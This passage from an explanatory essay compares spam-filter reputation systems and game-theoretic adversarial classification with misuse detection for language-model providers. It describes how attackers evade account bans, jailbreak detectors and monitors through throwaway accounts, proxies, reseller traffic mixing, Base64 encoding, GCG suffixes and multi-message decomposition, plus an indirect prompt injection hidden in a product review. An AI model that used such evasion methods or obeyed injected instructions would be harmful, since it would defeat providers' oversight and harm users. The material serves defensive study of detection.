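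Spammers can also send their mail through a reputable provider. Taylor and colleagues describe programs that created thousands of free email accounts. The sign-up page had a puzzle meant to stop programs, but spammers passed the puzzles on to people, some of whom were paid while others thought they were unlocking another website. Mail from these accounts carries the provider's valid signature. A filter that blocks the provider's domain would also block all its honest users, so the provider has to find the bad accounts. Taylor and colleagues found this harder than filtering incoming mail, because the provider doesn't always learn whether recipients considered a message spam.

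A hijacked account is even more useful to a spammer, because it comes with a history and a list of contacts. Hearn (*Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto*, 2014) recalls that Gmail relied heavily on the rule "Friends don't spam you" until criminals hijacked accounts on a large scale and used them to spam the owners' friends. He thought the rule could work again if accounts were secure enough.

### How filters treat new senders

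Spammers keep switching to new identities, so filters treat any sender without a history as suspect. Microsoft's *response to trust based messages* argues that a first-time sender with a valid DKIM signature should still count as possible spam. Some providers limit how much mail a new sender can deliver while they work out whether the sender is a spammer. Others, according to the email delivery site Word to the Wise, put some of the mail in the spam folder to see whether recipients look for it there and retrieve it.

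Reputation systems can misjudge honest senders who are new. SNARE was designed to judge senders early, but its false-positive rate on unfamiliar addresses was 5.2%, 26 times its usual rate. Singaraju and Kang saw no easy choice of starting score for new senders. Spammers can misuse each new identity for a long time if the score is high, but a low score may lead other servers to refuse a new organisation's mail, leaving the organisation no chance to improve its score.

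A reputation system can judge a newcomer by its surroundings. *Building a Dynamic Reputation System for DNS* describes Notos, which scores domains it has never seen by comparing how they use the network with how known criminals do. SNARE similarly uses neighbouring addresses. But an honest sender who rents a server from a careless hosting company starts with its neighbours' bad reputation.

### Rules for bulk senders since 2024

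In February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo began enforcing stricter rules for bulk senders, roughly those sending at least 5,000 messages a day to their users. According to Twilio, which sends email for businesses, Gmail requires these senders to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* also lists a one-click way to unsubscribe among the requirements, which gives people an alternative to reporting a newsletter as spam. The French provider laposte.net began requiring authentication for all mail in September 2025.

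Google also tells senders to keep the share of their mail that users report as spam below 0.10%, and never to let it reach 0.3%, according to DMARCguard, a company that sells email authentication tools. For a sender of 5,000 messages, five reports reach the first limit and 15 reach the second. Under the simple formula for Gmail's 2006 reputation score, a sender with 0.3% complaints could still score 99.7. Such a strict limit makes sense if most people who receive spam don't report it.

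These rules mainly make it harder to forge a domain or to send bulk mail without a domain that filters can score. A spammer can still register a domain and set up all three checks. Kaspersky's figure for 2025 shows that spam was still common, but it includes blocked spam, so it can't show whether the rules reduced the amount reaching inboxes.

### What a reputation system needs

Reputation works only if senders have identities that are hard to forge, costly to replace and active often enough to score.

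If spammers could forge a bank's domain, they could exploit its good reputation and ruin it. DKIM and DMARC largely prevent this for domains whose owners use them. They don't help when a criminal steals the password to a real account, because the provider signs the criminal's mail like any other.

The cost of replacing an identity matters because spammers can abandon one as soon as its reputation falls. What they pay for each delivered message is

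cost per message = cost of a new identity ÷ messages delivered before its reputation falls

If a domain costs $10 and delivers 100,000 messages before filters block it, each message costs a hundredth of a cent. If providers let a new domain deliver only 500 messages before judging it, the cost rises to 2 cents per message, which is too much for most advertising spam. Limits on new domains therefore deter much of the spam that the price of a domain alone can't, although they also restrict honest newcomers.

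IP addresses are becoming less useful for tracking sender reputation. IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, has so many addresses that blocking them one by one or in large ranges is much less practical. Mueller therefore expected domains to become the main basis of reputation.

Researchers have also proposed requiring senders to pay a fee for every message or have their computers solve a time-consuming problem. Either requirement would burden even a spammer with endless new identities. But *SoK* notes that requiring computation never caught on. Buchheit, who created Gmail, objected to a plan by internet providers to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery. He argued that a good reputation system could deliver mail reliably without shutting out charities and start-ups that couldn't pay.

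A filter has to see enough mail from a sender to measure its behaviour. Suppose users report 0.1% of one sender's messages and 0.3% of another's. After 1,000 messages from each, the expected number of reports is one for the first sender and three for the second. But if reports are independent, the first sender has about an 8% chance of getting three or more. After 10,000 messages from each, the expected numbers are 10 and 30, and the filter will rarely confuse the two. Spammers usually send enough mail for the filter to measure them quickly, because they need high volume to make money. Snowshoe spammers avoid this by spreading their mail over so many identities that each one sends too little to judge.

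## Account history as a signal for language-model services

A language-model provider seems well placed to use reputation. A mail server needs SPF, DKIM and DMARC to work out where a message really came from, but a chatbot's provider usually knows which account sent a prompt because users log in. Accounts are also hard to forge, since sending prompts in another user's name requires stealing their account. It is much harder to keep users from easily replacing their accounts, and to observe each account often enough to learn anything from it.

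Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, list six kinds of information that a misuse detector could use:

- the user's prompt
- the model's first response, which the provider may hide from the user
- the earlier part of the conversation
- the user's past interactions with AI models
- other users' past interactions
- background information about the user

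The detectors based on perplexity and embeddings use little besides the prompt. The last three items on the list are the closest counterpart to an email sender's reputation. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind add that a provider may not want to use everything on the list, because of the cost, the loss of privacy and the inconvenience of "know your customer" checks, in which a business verifies its customers' identities. They don't measure how much each option would improve detection.

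### Identities a provider can score

The table lists five identities to which a provider could attach a reputation.

| Identity | What the provider can observe | How an attacker can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Its prompts, refusals and alarms | Sign up again with a disposable email address |
| Payment method | Which accounts have the same payer | Use a virtual or stolen card |
| Network address | Approximate location, and which accounts share it | Connect through a VPN or someone's home connection |
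| Organisation | The combined behaviour of its accounts | Set up a shell company |
| End user of a business customer | Often nothing | Sign up again with that business or another one |

An account is easy to score but also easy to abandon. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who opened ChatGPT accounts with temporary email addresses. The developer used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code before moving to a new one, so no account built up a history. OpenAI still found the activity through its large-scale monitoring for cyber abuse and banned all the accounts.

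Payment details are harder to replace, and they can connect accounts that otherwise look unrelated. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that paid with virtual cards, which exist only as numbers. These accounts also used disposable email addresses and residential proxies, which send traffic through home internet connections. Each account can then look to the provider like a different household, the same benefit spammers got from botnets.

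A network address is weak evidence of where someone is. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports on two clusters of accounts whose users were probably in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. These users reached it through VPNs, which replace a user's network address with another. Shah and colleagues think a provider might have to prohibit VPNs before it could trust location as a signal. That would also shut out people who use a VPN for privacy or because their employer requires it.

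An organisation is harder to replace if the provider checks that it exists. Without that check, it can be as easy to replace as an account. Anthropic banned what it calls a "fleet of throwaway organizations" belonging to a single app studio. It also found that one AI company had resold access to American models through a shell company not obviously linked to it.

### Resellers and shared accounts

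Many people use language models through another company's application, which sends all its users' prompts to the model from one account. To the provider, this account resembles a shared mail server. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker and everyone sends the same number of prompts, even a perfect detector would find that 99.9% of the account's prompts were harmless. Gmail's 2006 formula would have given a mail server with that record a reputation of 99.9. Banning the account would cut off 999 other users for each attacker it stopped.

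Anthropic came across such an account while investigating a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The account had a randomly generated email address and looked like a single user's, but it belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. These customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them had drafted the whole application in about an hour, so the application made up only a small part of the account's history.

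Some resellers deliberately mix unauthorised traffic with ordinary traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It sent prompts for unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, and mixed them with ordinary customers' requests to make them harder to detect. The network spread its activity over many identities, as a snowshoe spammer does, and each identity also carried innocent traffic.

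In other cases, the harm is visible only across the whole account. In April 2026, Anthropic found that an app studio was using Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps. Over two weeks, they talked to at least 25,000 users, who had been told that the service was fully human. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception, so even an excellent prompt detector would have had very little evidence of it.

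A provider could ask business customers to attach a permanent code to each end user's prompts. It could then score each user separately and ask the customer to remove any who score badly. The provider would have to trust the customer to assign the codes honestly, just as an email recipient has to trust Gmail to control who sends mail from Gmail accounts. This should work for an ordinary company that wants to keep its access, but a reseller that exists to hide its customers could invent new codes as easily as it opens new accounts.

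### Bans and replacement accounts

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of the usage policy as one reason for a ban, so Anthropic does consider an account's history. Another listed reason is signing up from an unsupported country, and the total doesn't show how many bans were related to jailbreaks.

Banned users often come back. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One of the scientists had tried to get help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. The platform's operator regained access within days, and within weeks was continuing to develop it using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

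Banning accounts one at a time has little effect on someone with thousands of them, so providers try to find all the accounts that the same operator controls. Anthropic has linked accounts by their network addresses, shared payment methods, technical details of their requests and coordinated timing. It then tries to identify the organisation behind them and ban all the accounts at once. Companies also exchange information about attackers, much as small mail servers could pool their sender scores in RepuScore. For example, one of OpenAI's 2025 investigations began with a tip from Meta.

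Attackers know that platforms link related accounts. One of the Chinese operations that OpenAI banned in 2026 had used ChatGPT to edit a report on running Facebook accounts. The report recommended creating backup accounts and keeping the accounts' activities separate so that Facebook wouldn't notice they were coordinated.

Linking requests works best against attackers who need a lot of traffic. The three distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 involved about 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account. A prompt that looks harmless by itself stands out when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Linking helps less against a person who wants one forbidden answer, because there is much less activity to link.

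Raising the price of an account also deters jailbreakers less than it deters spammers, except for casual jailbreakers. Suppose a jailbreak takes 200 attempts, and the provider bans each account after 20. At $20 per account, the attacker would have to spend $200 on ten accounts. No advertiser would pay that to deliver one spam email, but someone who badly wants the answer might, especially if the same jailbreak then works for other questions.

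Like email providers, model providers can restrict new accounts. For its model Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common trick for making the model reveal its hidden reasoning. Such limits are useful because they apply before an account has done anything wrong.

### Identity checks and verified access

A provider can make new identities harder to obtain by checking who the user is. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when its systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* reports that the check, introduced for some new accounts in April 2026, involves a government ID and a live selfie. This is a much bigger obstacle than a new email address, but it may not stop a well-funded reseller, who could pay other people to pass the check,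 as spammers paid people to solve sign-up puzzles.

For the most sensitive work, a provider can give access only to people it has already approved. Shah and colleagues suggest asking applicants what they want to use the model for, then checking over time whether their prompts match that use. The provider could also look at government ID, lists of known terrorists and the applicant's past prompts. Shah and colleagues compare this to gene synthesis, where US guidance recommends that companies check both the DNA sequence a customer orders and whether the customer is a legitimate scientist.

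They describe two ways to set this up. One would give approved users a separate version of the model and everyone else a version without the dangerous capability. The other would give everyone the same model and run a permission check only when a prompt touched on sensitive material. Most users would never encounter the check, but it would depend on a detector that recognises sensitive prompts, and attackers could try to evade that detector like any other. Still, recognising that a prompt is about toxins is easier than deciding whether its author means harm.

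Anthropic's cases from biology show why the second question is hard. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins and a program for optimising them. The stated goal was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the same work could produce paralysing agents. Anthropic had built its classifier to keep novices from making known biological weapons, so it let most of this work through, as intended. An honest researcher and a dishonest one could send the same prompts, so no detector that reads only the text can tell them apart. Anthropic concludes that it can offer advanced biological capabilities safely only through programs for trusted users.

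Knowing who someone is doesn't always show what they intend. One researcher in a credible institutional setting studied how bird flu adapts to mammals, and the work included plans for mutations that might help the virus spread through the air. Confirming that this person was a real scientist would not have resolved Anthropic's concern. Someone would still have to judge the project and the institution, which takes expertise that an AI company may not have.

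### When adding up scores helps

A long account history can make a mediocre detector useful. Suppose a detector flags 0.5% of harmless prompts and 40% of jailbreak attempts. An honest user who sends 200 prompts can expect one false alarm. If alarms are independent, only about one such user in 100,000 will get eight or more. An attacker who makes 50 attempts can expect 20 alarms and will almost certainly get at least eight. A provider could therefore ban accounts after eight alarms and make few mistakes, whereas banning them after one alarm would remove most of these honest users.

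In practice, false alarms tend to come from the same people. If the detector flags one in ten of a crime novelist's prompts, the novelist will set off about 20 alarms in 200 prompts and look just like the attacker. The calculation also assumes that attacks set off more alarms than harmless prompts do. If an attacker writes fluent jailbreaks that the detector scores like ordinary text, counting alarms over more prompts won't help.

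The audit by Pratap and colleagues, in which a perplexity detector flagged nothing, also tested a monitor on attacks that split a harmful goal across four messages, each of which could look harmless. A scorer estimated how much more typical each message was of an attack than of a normal conversation. The monitor kept a running total of these scores over each conversation and raised alarms by the same CUSUM rule as CPD Online. The table shows the results for 6,000 conversations, 1,000 with each of six open models.

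| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreak | 306 | 2,220 | 2,526 |
| No successful jailbreak | 523 | 2,951 | 3,474 |
| Total | 829 | 5,171 | 6,000 |

The monitor's recall was 12% and its precision 37%. It also flagged 15% of the conversations without a successful jailbreak, which Pratap and colleagues call clean. Since 42% of all the conversations ended in a jailbreak, flagging at random would have given a precision of about 42%, so an alarm from the monitor was weak evidence that the attack had failed.

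The monitor's flag rate also bore little relation to how often attacks succeeded. It flagged 12.7% of conversations with DeepSeek-R1, where 75.7% of attacks succeeded, and 26.8% of conversations with Gemma 4, where 21.0% succeeded.

The "clean" conversations may not have been innocent. All 6,000 seem to have been attack attempts, so many of the 523 apparent false alarms may have been correct detections of attacks that failed. If so, the 15% figure doesn't measure how often the monitor would flag an honest user, and the monitor would still have missed about 86% of all attacks.

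The test may also be unfair to the original monitor. Its designers hadn't specified how to add up the scores, so Pratap and colleagues chose the CUSUM rule. A keyword search, which easily misses reworded requests, scored half of the conversations, and a language model scored the other half. The published recall combines the two, so the language model's recall may have been well above 12%. On the other hand, the attackers didn't know about the monitor and didn't try to avoid it.

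The original monitor had a 93% success rate on its own benchmark, DecomposedHarm. Pratap and colleagues think it did so well because the individual steps in that benchmark were more suspicious. This is plausible, because a running total can only build on evidence that is already in the scores. If attacks score an average of 0.1 points higher per message than harmless conversations, the average difference between their totals grows to 10 points after 100 messages and gradually becomes distinguishable from the noise. Without an average difference per message, no such gap builds up.

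Adding up an account's detector scores doesn't produce a useful reputation if the scores are uninformative. Gmail's reputation scores worked partly because recipients corrected the filter's mistakes by reporting spam. A chatbot account's history may consist mainly of the detector's own verdicts, in which case a user whose jailbreaks all get past the detector has a clean record. To make account history as useful as Gmail's scores, a provider needs evidence from outside the detector, such as a tip from another company or an investigation by its staff. Failed attempts can also help, since many attackers trigger refusals before they find a prompt that works.

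### Privacy, wrongful bans and attackers with clean records

To build a history, a provider has to keep records of what people ask, which can include medical problems and business secrets. Some business customers pay for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store their prompts. The platform for life scientists used such a service to hide its users' requests. Anthropic now argues that keeping some data is necessary to detect misuse in sensitive areas of biology. A provider could compromise by storing only the detector's scores, but it then couldn't rescore old prompts after improving the detector, or show a banned user what they had done wrong.

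Published figures on appeals give a rough idea of how often bans are mistaken. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is 10.6% of appeals but only 0.4% of the number of accounts banned in that period. In the previous six months, it overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, or 3.3%. The true share of mistaken bans is probably between 0.4% and 10.6%, because many people who lose an account unfairly never appeal, and those who do appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. That range corresponds to between about 42,000 and 1.2 million mistaken bans in the first half of 2026.

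A mistaken ban does more harm than a mistaken refusal, because a banned user can't rephrase the question and try again. Linking accounts can make this worse, because people who share an office network or payment card may lose their accounts together. In doubtful cases, Shah and colleagues list milder responses, such as inserting a reminder that the model should probably refuse, or switching the user to a weaker model.

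Account history also can't stop a first offence. An attacker may have used an account honestly for years, or may have built up a good record in preparation for an attack. Criminals exploited this weakness in Gmail, which trusted mail from friends. A provider can safely add checks for accounts with a bad record, but it shouldn't skip the usual checks for accounts with a good one, especially where a single answer could do serious damage.

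Stolen accounts come with a good record. In one case that Anthropic investigated, criminals took a customer's API key, the password-like code that lets software use a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banks look for sudden changes in how a customer uses an account, and Shah and colleagues suggest that AI companies do the same. If someone suddenly uses a customer service key to write hacking tools, the change should be easy to notice, though it would be harder to notice if the key belonged to a security company.

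People who run open-weight models on their own computers need no account. Companies that host these models for others can still keep account histories, but attackers can avoid those companies. According to OpenAI, the strategy behind some Chinese influence operations emphasises running Chinese open-weight models locally. Attackers can also switch to a more permissive hosted service. After Anthropic's bans, the developer of the platform for life scientists changed it to send biology questions to other companies' models.

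### What could authenticate a web page

In an indirect prompt injection, the logged-in user is usually the victim, so counting the attack against their account would punish the wrong person. The provider needs to track the reputation of the text's source instead.

If the injection arrives by email, the mail system has already checked the sender's domain. For a web page, the encrypted connection gives similar evidence, because the site has to prove that it controls its domain name. But a domain often contains text that its owner didn't write. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a product-review page with a hidden instruction telling an AI agent to pay the page's creator. On a large shopping site, a stranger could put such an instruction in a customer review, where it would benefit from the site's good reputation. Comment sections and shared documents have the same problem, as do shared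 mail servers.

A digital signature could identify a document's author and show that nobody has changed the document since signing, but most documents an assistant reads have no signature. Zhang and colleagues suggest recording where each retrieved document came from, who wrote it and how recently it changed. They would also store a hash, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone edits it. An unexpected change to a company's refund policy would be a reason to check the document before an assistant relied on it. The same signal would be nearly useless on a news site, where pages change all day.

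These records could support a reputation score. Zhang and colleagues recommend looking for documents that keep turning up shortly before an assistant breaks its rules, and for documents that appear in the search results of many unrelated users. They did not test these signals. The signals should work best for public pages, because a provider whose assistants read the same page for thousands of users can compare what happened each time, whereas a private file that an assistant reads once has no history. Attackers can also avoid a bad reputation by registering new domains or breaking into respectable websites, as spammers do.

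Even a perfect check of the source wouldn't settle whether an assistant should follow the source's instructions. If a signed message from a real supplier tells an assistant to transfer money, the signature shows that the supplier sent it, but only the user can authorise the payment. An assistant can use a source's reputation to decide how much to believe a page, and perhaps whether to read it at all, but it shouldn't treat a good reputation as permission to follow instructions that the user never asked it to follow.

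## Game-theoretic models and whether their assumptions hold for jailbreaks

Providers mostly learn about an attack after someone has used it. Game theory offers a way to prepare sooner. A filter's designer who knows what attackers gain by getting a message through, and what they lose by making each change to it, can work out which changes attackers would find worthwhile and train the filter to catch the altered messages.

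### The cheapest change that gets through

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Each player has a utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player. In the paper's experiments, the filter gains 1 unit of utility for each correct decision and loses 1 for each spam message it misses. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it blocks, depending on the experiment.

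These utilities determine the filter's threshold. Blocking a message is worthwhile only if the odds that it is spam exceed

(gain from delivering legitimate mail + loss from blocking it) ÷ (gain from blocking spam + loss from missing it)

which is (1 + 10) ÷ (1 + 1) = 5.5 with the mildest penalty and about 500 with the harshest.

The spammer gains 20 units for each spam message delivered and, in the simplest version, loses 1 unit for each added word. The spammer's best plan is to find the change that gets the message past the filter with the smallest loss, and to make it only if that loss is less than 20 units.

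In the invented mortgage example, the advertisement scored 13 points and the filter flagged anything above 3, so the spammer has to lower the score by 10 points. Adding the word "draft" lowers it by 4, and "meeting" and "Thursday" lower it by 3 each. Adding all three is the cheapest way past the filter, costing 3 units and leaving the spammer a profit of 17. If a delivered message were worth only 2 units, adding the words would cost more than the message was worth, and the spammer would send the advertisement unchanged.

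When all words take the same effort to add, the spammer adds the most effective ones first. When the effort varies, for example because longer words take more, finding the combination that takes the least effort is NP-hard. Dalvi and colleagues approximated the solution by rounding the word weights, which was fast enough for real emails.

### A filter prepared for the disguise

The filter's designer can make the same calculation as the spammer. For each message that arrives, the prepared filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that a spammer would have turned into it:

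P(message arrives | spam) = P(message | spam), if a spammer would send it unchanged, + P(original | spam) for every original whose cheapest disguise is this message

In the mortgage example, the disguised advertisement had odds of 8 to 1 of being spam, just low enough to get through. According to the invented word frequencies, spam without the three extra words is far more common than spam with them, by a factor of

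(0.999 ÷ 0.001) × (0.99 ÷ 0.01) × (0.995 ÷ 0.005) ≈ 20 million

Since every plain mortgage advertisement would now arrive in this disguise, the odds that the disguised message is spam rise by the same factor, to about 160 million to 1, and the prepared filter blocks it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table shows how much spam each filter missed when the penalty for blocking legitimate mail was smallest.

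| Spammer's method | Naive Bayes | Prepared filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | Not tested |
| Adding up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer added words, naive Bayes missed every spam message, but the prepared filter missed about as many as naive Bayes had missed without an attack. It was less successful when the spammer substituted synonyms. It also blocked fewer legitimate messages than naive Bayes (none instead of two when the spammer added words). Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer is unlikely to send an undisguised advertisement, so a message that looks like one is probably innocent.

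That reasoning is risky. Taken literally, the formula gives the plain mortgage advertisement a spam probability of zero, because a spammer who follows the theory would always disguise it. A spammer who doesn't know the theory could send the plain version and get through. The experiment couldn't reveal this weakness, because the simulated spammer always made exactly the changes the filter was designed for.

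### Repeated rounds and what each side must know

Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter take turns. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes copy of the current filter on that filter's decisions, then chose the words that worked best against the copy. The prepared filter beat ordinary naive Bayes in every round, but its average utility did not converge and kept alternating between two values.

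The cycle came from the spammer's use of good words. Once retraining has made a word useless, the spammer stops using it. The word then becomes rare in spam, so the next filter treats it as a good word again, and the spammer goes back to it. Keeping earlier spam in the training data would probably make the filter less prone to this. A jailbreak detector retrained only on recent traffic has the same weakness, because old jailbreaks remain available online.

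The model also assumes both players know a great deal. The spammer knows the filter's exact word weights but believes the filter isn't prepared for disguised spam. The filter's designer has clean training mail and knows how much the spammer gains from a delivery and loses by each change. Dalvi and colleagues admit that players are unlikely to know all this, but think each could make a rough guess. A designer's guess about the attacker's gains and losses is more plausible for spammers, who mostly want to sell something, than for jailbreakers. A bored teenager and a criminal might send the same prompt but would give up after very different amounts of effort.

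One could drop the assumption about who knows what and look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists in a special case, where each change to a message either lowers the spammer's utility by 1 unit or is impossible. In general, there are too many possible filters to search. With ten words that can each be present or absent, there are 1,024 possible messages, and the number of ways to sort them into spam and legitimate mail has 309 digits.

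### When the filter moves first

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, made the problem manageable by restricting the filter to weighted sums and applying a simple penalty for changing messages. In their game, the filter's designer first chooses a list of weights, w. The sender sees them and then changes the messages. A single player represents all senders, including honest ones.

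If all messages matter equally, the two sides try to minimise these costs:

filter's cost = average loss from wrong decisions on the changed messages + (a ÷ 2) × (length of w)²

sender's cost = average loss from high spam scores + (b ÷ 2) × average squared distance that the messages moved

The constant a penalizes large weights, and b sets the penalty for changing a message. The distance is between the old and new feature vectors.

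Solving such a two-level game is NP-hard in general, because the designer has to work out the sender's best reply to every possible filter. But with these costs, the best reply has a simple form:

new vector = old vector − (s ÷ b) × w

where s is how much one more point of spam score would hurt the sender. So every message moves straight against the filter's weights, and its score falls by s × (length of w)² ÷ b. The designer can put this formula into the filter's cost and solve a single problem, though standard methods may find a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood.

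Suppose a filter gives two words weights of 2 and −1, and a message contains the first word three times and the second once. Its score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. With s = 1 and b = 2, the sender changes the word counts by (−1, +0.5) to (2, 1.5), which lowers the score to 2.5. The sender's penalty for the change is (2 ÷ 2) × (1² + 0.5²) = 1.25, half of the 2.5 reduction in score.

The formula also shows why large weights are dangerous. Doubling all the weights doubles the original score but makes the sender's reduction four times as large. Lowd and Meek had found the same weakness in the maximum-entropy filter, whose extreme weights helped anyone who could discover them.

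In the version that worked best, s is close to 1 for messages with high spam scores and close to 0 for messages the filter already accepts. Honest senders therefore have little reason to change their messages. At the lowest penalty for changes that Brückner and Scheffer report, the model added or removed about 32 words per spam message and 3 per legitimate one. Chatbot users probably behave similarly, since an honest user has no reason to reword a prompt unless the detector blocks it.

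### When both sides move at once

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, studied the same players and costs, but with both sides choosing at the same time, without seeing the other's move. The natural solution is then a Nash equilibrium. If there are several, each player may aim for a different one, and both can do arbitrarily badly.

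Two of the three researchers had published conditions for a single equilibrium in 2009, but the third, Kanzow, found a flaw in the proof. The corrected version requires the penalties to be large enough. If all messages matter equally, a × b ≥ 1 is sufficient. In experiments, the method still reached a single solution when a × b was as low as a quarter, but at much lower values some runs reached different equilibria or none.

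The order of moves matters because Nash strategies offer no guarantee against an opponent who can test the filter first. Any chatbot user can do that, so the Stackelberg order, in which the defender moves first, fits jailbreaks better. But the Stackelberg model overstates what the attacker knows unless the detector is public, since a user otherwise sees only whether a prompt gets through, not the detector's weights.

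Both papers used the same four email collections, each with 75,000 to 170,000 messages. In one test of the Nash model, Brückner and colleagues trained filters on 400 messages and tested them on mail that a simulated sender had either left alone or changed according to the equilibrium. The table shows the F1 scores of ordinary logistic regression and its Nash version.

| Collection | Ordinary, unchanged mail | Nash, unchanged mail | Ordinary, changed mail | Nash, changed mail |
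|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter did better when the sender attacked as the theory predicted, but worse when the sender did not attack. At the email provider, preparing for an attack raised the score by 0.013 if the attack came and lowered it by 0.033 if it did not.

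A more realistic test used real mail that arrived after the training messages, in some cases years later. Each study made 80 comparisons, covering 20 time periods for each of four collections. The Nash filter did significantly better than logistic regression in 59 of them and significantly worse in 5. The best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than logistic regression in 57 and significantly worse in 5. It did significantly better than the Nash filter in 16, significantly worse in 14, and not significantly differently in the other 50, so the order of moves made hardly any difference in practice.

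Spam changes over time for many reasons, so these results don't prove that the models predicted what spammers did. The models may have produced filters that cope well with any kind of change. A third Stackelberg filter was designed for the worst case, in which the sender's only aim is to harm the filter. It beat logistic regression in 29 comparisons and never lost to it, but it lost to the other two Stackelberg filters far more often than it beat them. Spammers want to sell things, so assuming pure malice made the filter defend against changes they had no reason to make.

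The benefit shrank as the filters got more training examples, and the Nash filters took up to 150 times as long to train. Jailbreak detectors often train on far more than 400 examples, so they might gain less. Brückner and colleagues also had trouble choosing b, which sets how heavily the model penalizes the spammer for changing a message. It strongly affected performance on future mail but made almost no difference on the most recent mail available for tuning. A provider would have the same difficulty, because it can't observe how hard it is for jailbreakers to change their prompts.

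### Vectors without a text and rewrites without a price

In the two-word example, the best reply was a message that contains the second word one and a half times, which is impossible. The Stackelberg theorem rules out this problem by assuming that every possible feature vector corresponds to some message.

No text detector meets this condition. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) points out that texts of limited length over a fixed vocabulary form a finite set, so they can produce only finitely many vectors. Removing the length limit doesn't help, because all possible texts could still be put in a numbered list, which is impossible for the points of a continuous space. Many embedding models also scale every vector to the same length, so a step directly against the weights leads to a vector that no text can have.

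The assumption fails even for Brückner and Scheffer's own spam filters, which record only whether each word is present or absent. Those filters still worked well, so this failure alone is not enough reason for a provider to reject the approach. The formula will be roughly right if there is a text near every vector an attacker might want. If suitable texts are scarce, the attacker will end up elsewhere in the space, and the provider will have trained the filter against the wrong attack. Nobody seems to have measured how well real jailbreaks cover the space around a detector's threshold.

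The model's penalty for changing a message is a bigger problem. It grows with the square of the distance the message moves, so doubling the distance quadruples the penalty. More changes did mean more work for a spammer who added words by hand in 2004. But a language model can now rewrite a whole message, changing nearly every word, for a fraction of a cent, as Josten and Weis found.

Embedding distance is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Encoding a request in Base64 takes almost no effort but moves its embedding far enough to evade a detector. A GCG suffix, which took about 45 minutes of computing per request in the first perplexity study, seems to move the embedding much less. A model that uses distance to measure effort will therefore overestimate the effort for Base64 and underestimate it for the suffix.

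Dalvi and colleagues' model is more flexible here because it allows a different penalty for each word change. But it adds up the penalties for separate changes, so it can't represent a rewrite that replaces 50 words for one small penalty. A designer could base the penalty for each complete rewrite on the computing time and test prompts it takes, but would then lose the simple formula for the attacker's best response.

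The distance between the original prompt and the changed one also doesn't show whether the changed prompt still works. In Brückner and Scheffer's model, a spam message remains spam however much the spammer changes it. But a jailbreak rewritten to be close to an innocent question may get past the detector and receive only an innocent answer. The designer therefore has to check how the chatbot responds to the changed prompt.

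### What spam earns and what a jailbreak is worth

All these models need a number for what the attacker gains. Researchers have measured this unusually well for spam. For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated the Storm botnet and changed the links in some of its spam. People who clicked on an advertisement for medicines reached a harmless copy of the online shop, where the researchers could count attempts to buy.

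| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Advertisements sent | 347.6 million |
| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 |

The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $8 per million messages. Hiring someone to send spam cost a little under $80 per million, and the shop would probably have kept around half the revenue. Kanich and colleagues estimated that hired sending would have had to be 20 times cheaper to be profitable. They concluded that Storm's operators were probably advertising for themselves, and that margins might be thin enough for new defences to hurt profits. They also warned against applying their rates to other spam, since the rates came from one campaign with 28 sales.

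A spammer's income is roughly proportional to the number of messages that reach people. A filter that blocks 99% of spam cuts that income about a hundredfold, while the cost of sending stays the same. The filter doesn't have to stop every message, because the few that get through earn the spammer almost nothing.

Someone who wants one forbidden answer needs only one success. If each attempt independently has the same chance of being caught, the chance of getting through at least once in n attempts is

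1 − recallⁿ

| Independent attempts | Chance of success at 99% recall | Chance of success at 99.9% recall |
|---|---|---|
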